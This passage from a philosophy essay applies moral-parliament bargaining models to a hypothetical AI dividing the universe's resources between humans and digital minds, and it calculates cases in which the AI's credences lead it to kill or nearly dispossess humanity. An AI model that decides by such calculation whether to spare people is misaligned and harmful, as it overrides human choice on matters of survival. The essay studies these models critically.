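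The status quo would also give the negative utilitarian delegate some power, though less. The world now contains a great deal of suffering, so the delegate might welcome a deal that relieved it. But the delegate could still block the creation of a vast population of digital minds if their lives added more suffering than the deal removed, even if almost all of them were very happy.

A delegate can win without a complete veto. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the exact condition under which a theory with little credence gets its favourite of two options outright. Suppose the majority theory scores its own favourite at 1, the minority's favourite at 0.5 and deadlock at 0. The minority theory scores its own favourite at 1, the majority's favourite at 0 and deadlock at 0.99. The minority then wins as soon as the odds in its favour exceed 1 to 100, a credence of just under 1%. This is because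 deadlock is almost as good as victory for the minority, while the majority would do much worse under deadlock than under the minority's favourite.

The worst-case point avoids the veto, because it gives the negative utilitarian its worst outcome too, a universe in full use. Suppose that suffering is proportional to the resources in use, and that the AI leaves a fraction e of them idle. The negative utilitarian then scores e and the total view scores 1 − h − e. With a credence q in negative utilitarianism, the formula peaks where

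q/e = (1 − p − q)/(1 − h − e)

Since h is tiny, e ≈ q/(1 − p), so at 1% credence the AI would leave about 1.1% of the universe empty. Humans would still get 0.033%.

With two delegates, extinction with everything wasted has the same scores as the worst-case point, (0, 0). With three delegates the scores differ, and whether anyone survives depends on which of the two is the disagreement point. The table's first row is safe for humans only if (0, 0) is a benchmark for measuring gains. If it describes what the AI would actually do after a deadlock, even a tiny credence in negative utilitarianism is enough to cause extinction.

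A theory on which all outcomes are equally good causes a different problem. Greaves points out that if the AI gives such a theory any credence, the formula gives almost no guidance, because the theory can never gain anything and the product is therefore zero for every deal. This seems easy to fix, since the AI could exclude a delegate that is indifferent between all outcomes. It couldn't exclude the negative utilitarian on those grounds, because that delegate has very strong preferences.

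### What could justify a choice

Most real negotiations have a definite outcome if they fail. A union can strike, and a buyer can go to another shop. Moral theories have no obvious equivalent, but an AI's designers could create one, for example by programming the AI to leave everything alone until its parliament agrees. We would then know what would happen in a deadlock, but we'd still have to ask whether that outcome was a fair starting point for bargaining.

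The delegates can't bargain over which disagreement point to use either, because that negotiation would need a disagreement point of its own. The human delegate would ask for the status quo or ownership, and the total view's delegate would ask for efficient extinction.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever disagreement point makes the theory's recommendations satisfactory. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe this as treating the disagreement point as a free variable, which only has to be fairly simple and deliver acceptable answers. That may work for charitable donations, where many people have firm intuitions about the right answer, but it works much less well for dividing the universe between humans and digital minds, where the right answer is what people dispute. Someone who already thinks humans deserve a tenth will find ownership satisfactory, and someone who thinks they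 deserve almost nothing will prefer random dictatorship. The most we can do is test each disagreement point on easier cases and see whether its faults there would matter for this division.

**The status quo** is the option most familiar from real legislatures. The AI could actually implement it, and it doesn't depend on which other options the AI considers. It also guarantees living people a minimum, which is what most of them would probably ask for.

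The main fault of the status quo as a disagreement point is that it favours those who already have a lot and can refuse a bad deal. Those who have very little must accept almost anything. A delegate for farmed animals, for example, would start from today's factory farms and might agree to slightly larger cages because even those would be an improvement. Humans benefit from this bias in the table only because they happen to be doing well when the talks begin. If the AI had taken over the world's energy and land before consulting its parliament, humans would start the talks owning nothing.

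The status quo is also hard to define for a machine that already runs power stations and hospitals. "Doing nothing" might mean that it keeps running them as before, or that it switches itself off and lets the patients die. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention another version, in which deadlock leads to whatever is best on non-moral grounds. For a human, that might be the selfish choice, but an AI with only moral motives might have no such option.

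**The worst-case point.** This treats all theories alike, whoever currently owns what. Its weakness is that it can depend on terrible options that nobody wants. The grant-maker Abdullah, from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, shows how. Besides the vegan leaflets and the rat experiments, he has applications for cash transfers to poor communities and for the eradication of an infectious disease. His two theories score the four projects as follows:

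| Project | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in both theories. Without the rat experiments, the worst scores are 10 and 0. Disease eradication then wins with gains of 5 and 9, because cash transfers offer the all-species theory no gain. With the rat experiments on the list, the worst scores are −50 and 0. Cash transfers now offer gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600, while disease eradication offers 65 and 9, with a product of 585. Abdullah therefore switches to cash transfers because the list now includes an application he was never going to fund.

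The AI could make the same mistake. Suppose it could also fill the universe with digital minds in agony. This outcome scores −9 on the total view and 0 on the human-protecting view, since no humans would remain. The total view would then seem to have ten times as much to gain from any deal, and the human share would roughly triple, from 0.033% to about 0.11%, because of an outcome that no delegate had proposed.

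Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose taking the worst scores only from options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those on which no Pareto improvement is possible. This is a clear improvement because it excludes the rat experiments, and it still gives (0, 0) in the two-theory model. But the solution is incomplete, because if the AI gave even a tiny credence to a theory that ranked the universe of agony highest, that universe would be on the frontier and would distort the bargain again.

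**Random dictatorship** is also neutral between theories, and terrible options don't affect it because it depends only on what each theory ranks highest. The AI could carry it out, whereas the worst-case point might combine outcomes that can't occur together. Greaves uses it as the disagreement point when she presents the parliamentary model.

If the formula also weights each theory by credence, however, credence counts twice. In the AI's case, the lottery leaves the total view with p to gain and the human-protecting view with 1 − p, so the approximation for the human share becomes

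h ≈ p/(1 − p) × √k

Here the share depends on the odds p/(1 − p), rather than on their square root as it does from the worst-case point. At 1% credence, humans would get about 0.001% instead of 0.01%, and their delegate's score would fall from 0.99 to 0.91. Keeping the lottery but dropping the exponents would make credence count only once. At 10% credence, humans would then get 0.033%, the same as from the worst-case point.

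Lloyd also objects that random dictatorship reduces the influence of cautious theories. He sees no reason why a theory's influence should depend on its attitude to risk. The worst-case point has a similar effect, so the objection counts against both compared with ownership.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note a more awkward problem, which is that random dictatorship is well defined only if no theory is indifferent between several top-ranked options, unless the other theories are indifferent between them too. A human-protecting view might easily break this condition, because beyond some point it may be indifferent to who gets the rest. In the model, more resources for humans always raise its score slightly, so its delegate would take the whole universe if it won the draw. Suppose the delegate would instead take only 0.1%, for a score of 0.999, and leave everything else to digital minds. The total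 view would then score 0.9999 at deadlock and have almost nothing to gain from a deal. Humans would lose most of their share because their delegate would have taken less, which seems perverse. They would end up with about three millionths of the resources and a score of 0.75, compared with 0.011% and 0.991 if their delegate would have taken everything.

**Proportional ownership.** Lloyd defends proportional ownership on different grounds from the other candidates. He derives it from the idea that each theory should start with a fair share of what the decider has, rather than choosing it for its results. That share doesn't shrink because of risk aversion or change because some options are terrible. A theory also loses nothing by being easily satisfied, because nobody can force it to sell its share.

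In the AI's case, much depends on the meaning of "what the decider has". Jane can divide her fortune between two moral theories because it belongs to her. An AI that controls the world's farmland doesn't own it in that sense, and a rights-based delegate would say that the farmers do. If the AI put human property into the common pool, the human-protecting view would get back a tenth of the total, which is far more than humans hold in the model. But if the AI's credence in that view were below nine millionths, humans would end up with less than they had before. A careful version would leave existing property out of the pool and divide only what nobody owned, which would combine ownership with part of the status quo.

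Kaczmarek and colleagues use lottery tickets for things that the AI can't divide. For those things, the disagreement point becomes random dictatorship, with the same effects on cautious theories.

The other worry is that a 10% share is wasteful, at least from the total view's standpoint. Raising the human delegate's share from 0.033% to 10% raises the human-protecting view's score by only 0.003 and lowers the total view's by almost 0.1. The two scores aren't on a common scale, so this doesn't prove that the larger share is a mistake. Still, the human delegate would lose very little by trading away most of its tenth, and the total view's delegate would give a great deal for it. If the delegates bargain only over resources, that trade can't happen, because the total view's delegate has nothing else that the human delegate wants.

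## Survival as a separate vote or as part of a package

The human delegate wants resources and also a guarantee that the AI won't kill anyone. An AI that left enough food and energy for everyone would still have to decide whether to let them live.

Suppose the AI is choosing whether to spare humans, and that sparing them would reduce the value achievable under the total view by one millionth. As before, the AI has 90% credence in the total view and 10% in the human-protecting view.

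| Option | Total view's score | Human-protecting view's score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill humans | 1 | 0 |
| Spare humans | 0.999999 | 1 |

The weighted Nash formula may not settle the matter in humanity's favour, even though the sacrifice required is so small.

### Two options and nothing else

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove (Proposition 1) that when two theories disagree about which of two options is better, and the disagreement point is the worst-case point, the Nash bargaining solution is the same as random dictatorship. Random dictatorship is a lottery in which each option's probability equals the credence in the theory that prefers it.

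To see why, let x be the probability that humans survive. The worst-case point is (0.999999, 0), so the human-protecting view gains x and the total view gains (1 − x)/1,000,000. The AI maximises

x^0.1 × [(1 − x)/1,000,000]^0.9

The millionth shrinks every product equally, so it doesn't affect which x is best. The rest of the expression peaks at x = 0.1, so humans have a 10% chance of survival. Because of scale invariance, the AI ignores how little the total view would lose by sparing them, and their chance would be the same if the total view lost half of everything.

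Plant makes a similar complaint about lotteries. He imagines a diner with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is permissible. Drawing lots between meat and salad seems wrong to him because it ignores how much more is at stake on the first view than on the second.

Proposition 3 covers other disagreement points. On a graph with one theory's score on each axis, a straight line runs through the two options and extends in both directions to the points where one of the theories does no better than at deadlock. The solution is the available point closest to the one Proposition 1 would select if the two ends of this line were real options.

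If deadlock means extinction with all resources wasted, the disagreement point is (0, 0). Each extra point for the human-protecting view lowers the total view's score by a millionth, so the line continues until the human-protecting view scores a million and the total view scores zero. A lottery with a 10% chance of that endpoint would give the human-protecting view a score of 100,000. No such option exists. The closest available option is to spare humans, which scores 1 and ensures that they survive.

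A single formula gives both results. Let c be the cost of sparing humans on the total view, L the amount that view would lose at deadlock compared with its best outcome, and p the credence in the human-protecting view. If humans die at deadlock, the chance that they survive after bargaining is

x = p × L/c

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. At the worst-case point, L equals c, which leaves x = p. When deadlock wastes everything, L is a million times c. At 10% credence, humans are safe if deadlock would cost the total view at least ten times as much as sparing them. If digital minds would use everything at deadlock, L is zero and humans die.

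Under random dictatorship, humans have a 10% chance of surviving, because with only two options no other lottery is better for both delegates. If deadlock leaves humans alive, their delegate can refuse any lottery that puts them at risk, so they survive whatever the delegate's credence. Under proportional ownership, where delegates hold lottery tickets, the chance is again 10%.

### When a minority gets its way for certain

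The condition under which an improbable theory gets its favourite option outright has an exact form. Let theory 1 be the more probable theory, with favourite a₁, and let theory 2 be the less probable one, with favourite a₂. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the formula selects a₂ for certain if and only if

p₂/p₁ > [u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)]/[u₁(a₂) − u₁(d)] × [u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)]/[u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁)]

The fraction for theory 1 compares what the theory loses by giving way with what it still gains over deadlock. The fraction for theory 2 compares that theory's gain over deadlock with its gain over the rival option.

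If deadlock wastes all resources, the total view's fraction is 0.000001/0.999999 and the human-protecting view's is 1. The odds of 10 to 90 in favour of the human-protecting view are far above what the inequality requires, and any credence in that view above one in a million would be enough. At the worst-case point, the total view gains nothing over deadlock by sparing humans, so its fraction has a denominator of zero. The result is then a lottery unless the AI is certain of the human-protecting view.

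Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derived the inequality to find out when bargaining becomes fanatical, and they leave open whether real cases satisfy it. Giving up a millionth of the value on the total view to save humanity hardly looks fanatical, but the inequality applies equally to less appealing causes. If the AI had one-in-a-hundred-thousand credence in a theory that forbade dismantling the planet Mercury, and leaving Mercury alone meant giving up a millionth of the value on the total view, the bargain would protect Mercury too.

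### Bundling survival with everything else

In a separate vote from the worst-case point, the total view appears to have everything at stake, because the AI considers nothing else that it cares about. Bundled bargaining can correct this. Suppose the AI decides two issues together: whether to spare humans, and how to use everything else. The total view puts weight s on killing humans and 1 − s on everything else. The human-protecting view puts 0.9 on sparing humans and 0.1 on everything else. If x is the probability that humans survive and y is the fraction of everything else that goes to the total view's preferred use, the scores are

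total view: s(1 − x) + (1 − s)y

human-protecting view: 0.9x + 0.1(1 − y)

If the disagreement point is random dictatorship over the whole package, the total view has a 90% chance of winning both issues and the human-protecting view has a 10% chance, so they score 0.9 and 0.1. Two separate votes, each with its own worst-case disagreement point, would give them the same scores, so any gain over 0.9 and 0.1 comes from bundling.

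The trade is easiest to follow under Newberry and Ord's proportional chances voting, where delegates can swap votes between motions. With ninety delegates for the total view and ten for the human-protecting view, each vote carries a 1% chance of deciding an issue. If s is 10%, a vote on everything else is worth nine survival votes to the total view but only a ninth of one to the human-protecting view. The ten human-protecting delegates should therefore trade all their votes on everything else for survival votes, and both sides would benefit at any rate between a ninth of a survival vote and nine survival votes for each vote traded.

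The weighted Nash formula picks a price in that range. With the whole of everything else going to the total view, y is 1, and the AI maximises

(0.1 − sx)^0.9 × (0.9x − 0.1)^0.1

Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives

0.9s/(0.1 − sx) = 0.09/(0.9x − 0.1)

which simplifies to

x = 0.1 + 0.01/s

At s = 10%, humans have a 20% chance of survival, so their delegates have exchanged ten votes on everything else for ten more on survival. The chance rises as s falls, reaching 100% at s = 1/90 (about 1.1%) and staying there at any lower s. The total view still gets everything else, because taking any of it back would raise the human-protecting view's score too little to outweigh the total view's loss in the formula.

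If the disagreement point is instead the worst case for the whole package, (0, 0), then x = 0.1/s, so humans are safe whenever s is 10% or less.

| Total view's weight on killing humans (s) | Survival decided alone, from the worst-case point | Package, from random dictatorship | Package, from the worst-case point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
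| 2% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 12% | 20% |

With a cost of one millionth, bundling turns a 10% chance of survival into certainty, although neither the AI's credences nor the theories have changed. An AI that could use the matter and energy of many stars would probably have a very small s, since the space humans need would be a tiny part of its plans. An AI confined to Earth might have a much larger one. (Delegates might also strike deals before they know how large the universe is, which would change what each has to offer.)

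The chance of survival falls quickly above 1.1% because random dictatorship already gives the total view's delegate almost everything it wants. The delegate can gain at most 0.1 from any deal, and at s = 10%, guaranteeing human survival would use up all of that gain. Double counting credence also lowers the chance. Without the exponents, humans would be safe up to an s of about 5.3%, and at 10% they would have a 56% chance of survival.

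Bundling helps the human delegate only if that delegate has something to trade. Suppose it cared only about human survival and would leave everything else to the total view even if it won the draw. The total view's delegate would then have no reason to offer it anything, and humans would be back to a 10% chance of survival. Many rights-based views come close to this, because they include few claims about unowned resources. A delegate with ambitious plans for the rest of the universe would be better placed to protect humans, because it could give up those plans in exchange for their survival.

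### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the same effect with one person's decisions. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reducing extinction risk or to helping local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. Under total utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better, but giving the money to reduce extinction risk matters much more. Under common-sense morality, helping the homeless is slightly better, but not killing matters much more. The table lists total utilitarianism's score first.

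| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support local homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, Proposition 1 implies that she should toss a fair coin for each. Every combination then has a 25% chance, and the gamble has an expected score of zero on both theories. One possible result is that she kills someone and supports the homeless, which is far worse on both theories than letting two die and reducing extinction risk.

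If she treats them as one decision, the worst-case point on the Pareto frontier is (−10, −10). Letting two die and reducing extinction risk gains each theory 19 points, and the formula selects that option outright. Moving from this compromise towards the utilitarian favourite gains the utilitarian theory only one point for every 19 the other theory loses, so the formula still selects the compromise when credences are unequal, as long as each theory has at least 5% credence.

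Holding one lottery on whether humans survive and another on how to use everything else could make the AI equally incoherent. With 90% credence in one view and 10% in the other, there would be a 9% chance that it killed humans and then used everything else as the human-protecting view wanted.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. A small world is a model of a decision that leaves out the agent's other decisions. The grandest possible world, which includes all of them, is the most fundamental model, but nobody could use it in practice. A practical theory should give much the same answer across many smaller models, since no single one has a special claim to be correct. Nash bargaining does not do this. However, one of its attractive features also comes from bundling, because each issue in a bundle tends to go to the theory for which it matters most relative to that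 theory's other concerns.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the theories agree that the issues are separable. An AI that could compare the two theories' scores directly would spare humans if 0.1 × 0.9 was greater than 0.9 × s, which means whenever s was below 10%, whether it considered survival alone or with everything else. But comparing the scores is difficult, and Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that a version that normalises them to avoid direct comparisons has its own problem of small worlds. For example, an AI that rescaled every theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 in each decision would kill humans in a separate vote, by 90% to 10%, but would spare them in the package whenever s was below 10%.

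### How large should the package be?

Lloyd called this the problem of "scenario individuation" and thought that solving it would require a principled way to say where one choice ends and another begins. Lloyd, Kaczmarek and Plant later proposed a principle they call decisionism, which holds that an agent's options are the plans the agent can decide on in that situation. Under decisionism, Jenny should treat the four combinations as one choice because she can easily decide on any of them, and she should let the two people die and reduce extinction risk. She can't decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she doesn't have to bargain over one. Kaczmarek and colleagues make an exception for people who know they are about to die.

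Decisionism seems to recommend that an AI powerful enough to settle on a plan for all the matter within its reach should bargain over that whole plan, with human survival as one small part of it. This would usually be good for humans, because s tends to shrink as the rest of the plan grows. The principle also wasn't designed to protect them, which is encouraging. In the marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues, which doesn't use exponents, humans would be safe up to the 5.3% threshold. Their version without real lotteries would keep humans safe up to about 11%, above which the AI would kill them, because it would spare them only if the agreed lottery made survival more likely than not.

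However, this protection would depend on how well the AI could plan. Suppose an earlier version of the same AI could only plan for one river valley, where human farms covered half of the useful land. With s at 50%, random dictatorship would give the people there a 12% chance of survival. A more capable version with the same moral beliefs would spare them. Kaczmarek and colleagues could reply that what an agent should do often depends on what it is able to do. That is convincing when the inability is physical, but it is harder to accept that people's claim not to be killed gets stronger as the AI that might kill them gets better at planning.

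It is also unclear what counts as being able to decide on a plan, a question Kaczmarek and colleagues deliberately leave open. This may not matter much for most human decisions. But if an AI chooses a million-year plan today and will reopen the question next year, it matters whether today's choice counts as a decision.

Plant's example of a diner illustrates the issue with deals that delegates carry out over time. The diner could order the salad tonight to satisfy a theory with a strong duty not to harm, and in return do more charity work later to satisfy a utilitarian theory. The first theory would benefit immediately and the second only later. (Plant admits that bargains between moral theories are less intuitive than bargains between two friends.) In the AI's case, the order is much less favourable to the human delegate, who would receive a promise that the AI had to keep for as long as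 humans existed, while the total view could receive everything else soon after the deal.

If the AI later held a separate vote on survival, humans would again have a 10% chance. Their chance of surviving two such votes would be 1%, and their chance of surviving three would be 0.1%. The AI could reconsider sparing humans at any time, but it could never undo killing them. Later votes on the whole remaining future wouldn't help if the AI had already irreversibly committed everything else to digital minds, because the human delegate would have nothing left to trade. So the package protects humans only if the AI can bind its later self, or if it hands over the resources slowly enough that the human delegate still has something to trade.

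### Rights that a theory will not trade

Many people would object to buying survival with votes on other issues. A rights-based theory might forbid killing innocent people under any circumstances, and such a theory can't accept a half-measure. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a modified trolley case in which the decider could dangle the man's legs over the track, which would injure him but save him and one of the two strangers. This would still violate his rights rather than partially respect them.

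A package avoids this difficulty when s is small, because the AI can obey the ban on killing completely and compensate the total view elsewhere. When s is larger, the best available deal is a lottery. How would a delegate that ranked survival above everything else do in that negotiation? Strictly speaking, such a theory doesn't fit the model, because no ordinary numerical score can represent a concern that outweighs any amount of something else. But we can approximate it by moving the human-protecting view's weight on survival from 0.9 towards 1, while assuming that it would still use everything else for its own purposes if it won the draw. The survival formula then approaches

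x = 0.09 + 0.01/s

At s = 10%, humans have a 19% chance of survival instead of 20%. Putting survival above everything else slightly weakens the delegate's position, because it would give up everything else for even the smallest improvement on the 10% chance it has at deadlock. The delegate with a weight of 0.9 on survival would not accept less than 11.1%.

An absolutist delegate might instead refuse to endorse any plan that risked killing people. At s = 10%, refusing would leave humans with a 10% chance of survival under random dictatorship, when the deal would give them about twice that. Some rights-based theories would accept this result because they hold that one shouldn't take part in a wrong even to prevent a greater one. But the delegates are imaginary. Only the AI acts, and it risks killing humans under either lottery. Unless the theory is indifferent to the size of that risk, its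 delegate has good reason to take the deal.

Another response is to keep rights out of the bargaining. The AI could vote on them separately, so that nobody can exchange a life for something else. The human-protecting view would then lose its most useful bargaining tool, and from the worst-case point survival would go back to 10%. Alternatively, the AI could guarantee certain rights before the parliament meets, which would protect humans completely. But this gives a theory with 10% credence a veto over a theory with 90%, and it has the same problem as the vetoes that come from a favourable disagreement point. A strong negative utilitarian could demand an equally absolute ban on creating any being that might suffer.

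There is a further danger in letting delegates trade rights, which is that they represent theories and not people. A rights-based view that extends to every conscious being might care more about how the AI treats trillions of digital minds than about the fate of a few billion humans. Suppose its stakes and the total view's were as follows:

| Protection | Cost to the total view | Gain to the rights-based view |
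|---|---|---|
| Sparing humans | 10 | 20 |
| Protecting digital minds from abuse | 2 | 80 |

If the rights-based view has 10% credence, separate votes with the worst-case disagreement point would give each protection a 10% chance. Suppose the delegates then bargain over both together, with random dictatorship as the disagreement point. The rights-based delegate gives up its 10% chance of saving humans to raise the chance of protecting digital minds from 10% to about 17%. The total view's expected loss falls from 1.2 to about 0.35, and the rights-based view's expected gain rises from 10 to 13.8. Both delegates prefer this deal, under which humans are certain to die. A delegate that refused to trade one being's rights for another's would reject it and keep humanity's 10% chance of survival.

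## Trades between theories across possible universes

Delegates can also trade before they know the facts. This resembles bundled bargaining over present issues, except that the delegates trade votes in one possible universe for votes in another, and only one of the two may exist. In October 2014, the computer engineer Wei Dai described such a trade and concluded that delegates for the theories that put the most value on filling the universe with good lives may have no say over our universe, because it is too small.

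### Dai's thought experiment

Dai writes that people once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, and so an unlimited number of digital minds. He says the best current guess is that it will stop supporting life and deliberate computation after a finite time, with something like 10^120 operations performed by then. The exponent is rough. *Computational capacity of the universe* gives 10^120 as the most operations the universe can have performed so far, while *Universal Limits on Computation* argues that accelerating expansion also limits what any civilisation can compute in the future. An error of a few dozen orders of magnitude wouldn't matter, because Dai's alternative is a universe that supports at least 3^^^3 operations. That number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes.

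He then imagines two people at a time when both sizes seemed equally likely. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist who discounts it heavily. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns ($1 million). If it turns out to be huge, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom is happy with these terms because a little extra money in the huge universe could raise the chance of a good future there, and far more welfare depends on that future than on anything he could buy in the small universe.

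Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same deal with votes. Those who care about astronomical waste, the value lost when the universe's resources go unused, would trade their votes in universes like ours for votes in far larger ones. We now seem to live in a small universe, so the delegates they traded with should control the parliament.

Dai questioned this. He still seemed to care about astronomical waste, even assuming the universe could perform only 10^120 operations, and he asked whether he should stop. The puzzle made him more sceptical of moral parliaments, but he thought it might be a problem for other methods too, because an agent that forbids such trades may choose options that are worse according to every one of its theories. When richard_ngo (2019) asked *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai replied that this was "a central open problem" and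 that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper didn't seem to address it.

Another commenter in that discussion suggested separating attitudes to time from the other moral questions, with one delegate for each combination of egoism or altruism and a high or low discount rate. This would remove the difference in Tom and Eve's attitudes to time, but they would still differ in how much they care about size, and the commenter suspected that similar problems would reappear.

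### Two universes and two theories

Suppose the AI thinks a small and a large universe are equally likely, and has 50% credence in each of the total view and a human-protecting view. The large universe has 100 times the resources of the small one, so controlling it is worth 100 times as much to the total view. The human-protecting view, in this first version, cares equally about its share of control in either universe. If a is the total view's share of control in the small universe and b is its share in the large one, the expected scores are

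total view: 0.5a + 50b

human-protecting view: 0.5(1 − a) + 0.5(1 − b)

If the delegates don't trade, each controls half of whichever universe exists. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash formula selects the deal in the second row.

| | Total view's control of the small universe | Total view's control of the large universe | Total view's expected score | Human-protecting view's expected score |
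|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50% | 50% | 25.25 | 0.50 |
| Trade | 0% | 75% | 37.6 | 0.62 |

The total view trades away all its votes in the small universe because they are worth so little to it. The total view then gains 50b − 25.25 and the human-protecting view gains 0.5 − 0.5b. The product of these gains is largest when b is about 0.75, where both delegates expect to do better. If the universe turns out to be small, the human-protecting view controls all of it despite having only half the credence.

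The effect is greater when the human-protecting view is less probable. At 10% credence, the weighted formula gives that view all of the small universe and none of the large one. It keeps all of the small universe as long as its credence is at least about 9.1%. Below that, the total view would lose too much by giving up the small universe entirely, so the human-protecting view gets only part of it, falling to about 3% at 1% credence.

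### Who buys the votes

If human-protecting views buy the votes in small universes and ours counts as small, this trade is very good for humans. A theory with 10% credence could decide everything the AI does here. But its delegate would have no votes left in the large universe, where there may also be humans. A careful delegate would keep enough influence in both universes to guarantee human survival and trade away only the rest. The total view has no special reason to object, since humans need roughly the same amount of energy and matter wherever they live.

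The gain in resources matters less if the human-protecting view's score still levels off, and does so at the same absolute amount of resources in either universe. At 10% credence and with the worst-case disagreement point, a single bargain covering both possible universes raises the human share of the small one about sevenfold, from 0.033% to about 0.24%, but the view's score there only rises from 0.997 to just under 1.

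In Dai's argument, the buyers only need to care less about the size of the universe than the total view's delegate does. They don't need to care about humans. Average utilitarianism's delegate qualifies, because a larger population doesn't in itself raise the average. That delegate might prefer a universe of blissful digital minds to one that also contains less happy humans. The delegate of a theory on which any extreme suffering ruins a universe, however big, also qualifies, and might prefer having no humans to risking one of them suffering.

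Suppose the AI has 80% credence in the total view, 18% in average utilitarianism and 2% in a human-protecting view. If the total view trades its votes in the small universe to the other two in proportion to their credences, the human-protecting view goes from 2% of the votes to 10%, and average utilitarianism goes from 18% to 90%. The human-protecting view gains a little influence, but the majority is now average utilitarian instead of total utilitarian. Humans would be worse off if the total view would have spared them in exchange for a small concession and average utilitarianism would not.

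### Powerful agents and small universes

The delegates could also trade before they know how much power the agent they advise will have. Suppose the most influential quarter of all agents accounts for 62% of the total impact on welfare. A rule-based view that cares equally about whether each agent behaves well would gain by giving the total view control of that quarter in return for control of the other three quarters. If the two views started with equal influence over everyone, this trade would raise the rule-based view's share of agents from half to three-quarters and the total view's share of the impact from half to 62%.

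Under this deal, ordinary people would keep their promises and refrain from killing, while a very powerful AI would maximise total welfare. Dai's trade seems to imply the opposite for the AI in our universe, but in both trades the total view gains influence wherever the most welfare is at stake.

Whether our universe counts as small therefore depends on what other universes the delegates thought possible. Ours is negligible compared with a universe that allows 3^^^3 operations, so the total view would trade away its votes here. But if the only alternative had been a universe in which nobody could ever use resources beyond Earth, the total view would have wanted votes in ours. The human-protecting view would then have traded away its votes here, and humans could have lost most of their influence before the AI existed.

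### How much the prior probabilities decide

A prior probability is the probability that delegates give a possibility before they learn whether it is true. In the example with two universes, if the large one has a prior of only 0.1% instead of 50%, the total view's delegates keep about 47% of the small universe, so the trade makes little difference to who controls it. The large universe matters to these delegates roughly in proportion to its probability multiplied by its size. With 3^^^3 operations at stake, a prior of one in a trillion would be enough for them to sell all their votes in the small one.

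This trade looks like fanaticism, but under it the total view gives up its influence in almost every universe that is likely to exist. By that view's own standards, its delegate has no reason to object. But an infinite universe could prevent the trade. If total welfare there would be infinite whatever the AI did, simply adding up welfare would give the delegate no reason to want control of that universe.

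It is also unclear how much the delegates should be allowed to know. If they know everything the AI now knows about cosmology, they can't bet on the size of the universe because they have already learned it, but if they know no physics at all, they can make enormous bets. Somebody has to choose a level of knowledge between these extremes, and the choice could decide who controls the AI.

The delegates might also disagree about the facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people with different beliefs and goals who build a machine to act for both of them. He proves that if there is no other policy that both people would prefer, the machine must judge each person's interests by that person's beliefs. It must also shift priority over time towards whoever better predicts what the machine observes. Suppose two delegates start with equal priority, and the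 human-protecting delegate thinks there is a 50% chance that the universe is small, while the total view's delegate thinks the chance is 10%. If the AI then discovers that the universe is small, the human-protecting delegate will have five times as much priority as the other.

Delegates in one AI's parliament would normally share its factual beliefs, so this wouldn't happen in quite the same way. But a delegate who thinks both sizes are equally likely and has nine times as much at stake in the large universe would make the same trades as one who has equal stakes in both and thinks the large universe is nine times as likely. The result is harder to justify in the parliament, though. Critch's mistaken partner lost a bet about the facts, whereas the total view's delegate predicted the size of the universe as well as anyone, so its loss of influence is no evidence that the total view is wrong.

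### Must the AI honour a deal that nobody made?

No parliament met before physicists estimated the limits of computation. The argument for acting as though one had met rests on updateless decision theory, under which an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation. Both delegates would have endorsed the trade before the limits were estimated, since both expected to gain from it. Dai knew of no specific argument against applying the theory here, but he found the conclusion counterintuitive and noted that the theory might be wrong and that nobody had fully worked out its mathematics.

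Lloyd rejects the conclusion. In a comment on the essay where Plant discussed internal bargaining, Lloyd agrees that the obvious way to carry out such bargains would leave a decision-maker "governed by the dead hand of her past empirical evidence". He proposes honouring the contracts that the delegates would have made earlier if they had known what they know now. Delegates who knew that the universe was small would have had no reason to trade for votes in a large one, so the total view keeps its influence.

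This solves Dai's puzzle, and it fits the ordinary judgement that nobody can claim on insurance they never bought. But it also seems to cancel deals that the delegates actually made. Suppose an AI doesn't yet know the size of the universe, and its delegates agree to the trade in the table. Under Lloyd's rule, the deal lapses as soon as the AI learns the size, so the delegates could never rely on it, and both would expect to do worse. An AI could avoid this by keeping agreements that its parliament actually reached and ignoring hypothetical ones. How humans fare would then depend on whether the AI convened its parliament before or after it learned the relevant facts.

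Lloyd handles moral discoveries differently. Each delegate is certain that its own theory is true, so each expects a perfectly reliable oracle to endorse it. Both would therefore spend resources to consult the oracle and accept that the theory it endorsed would receive all the resources. The losing delegate would have agreed to this because it was certain of winning, whereas Dai's total view loses control even though no oracle has rejected it.

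The total view would have a better reason to honour the trade if the large universes actually existed. *Universes can specialize* (2026) considers cooperation between universes that can never communicate, in which each side predicts what the other will do and cooperates only if the other would cooperate in return. One deal it mentions gives a set of preferences more power in futures where more is at stake for them. If an AI in a huge universe kept its side of such a deal, the total view would receive something for the votes it gave up here.

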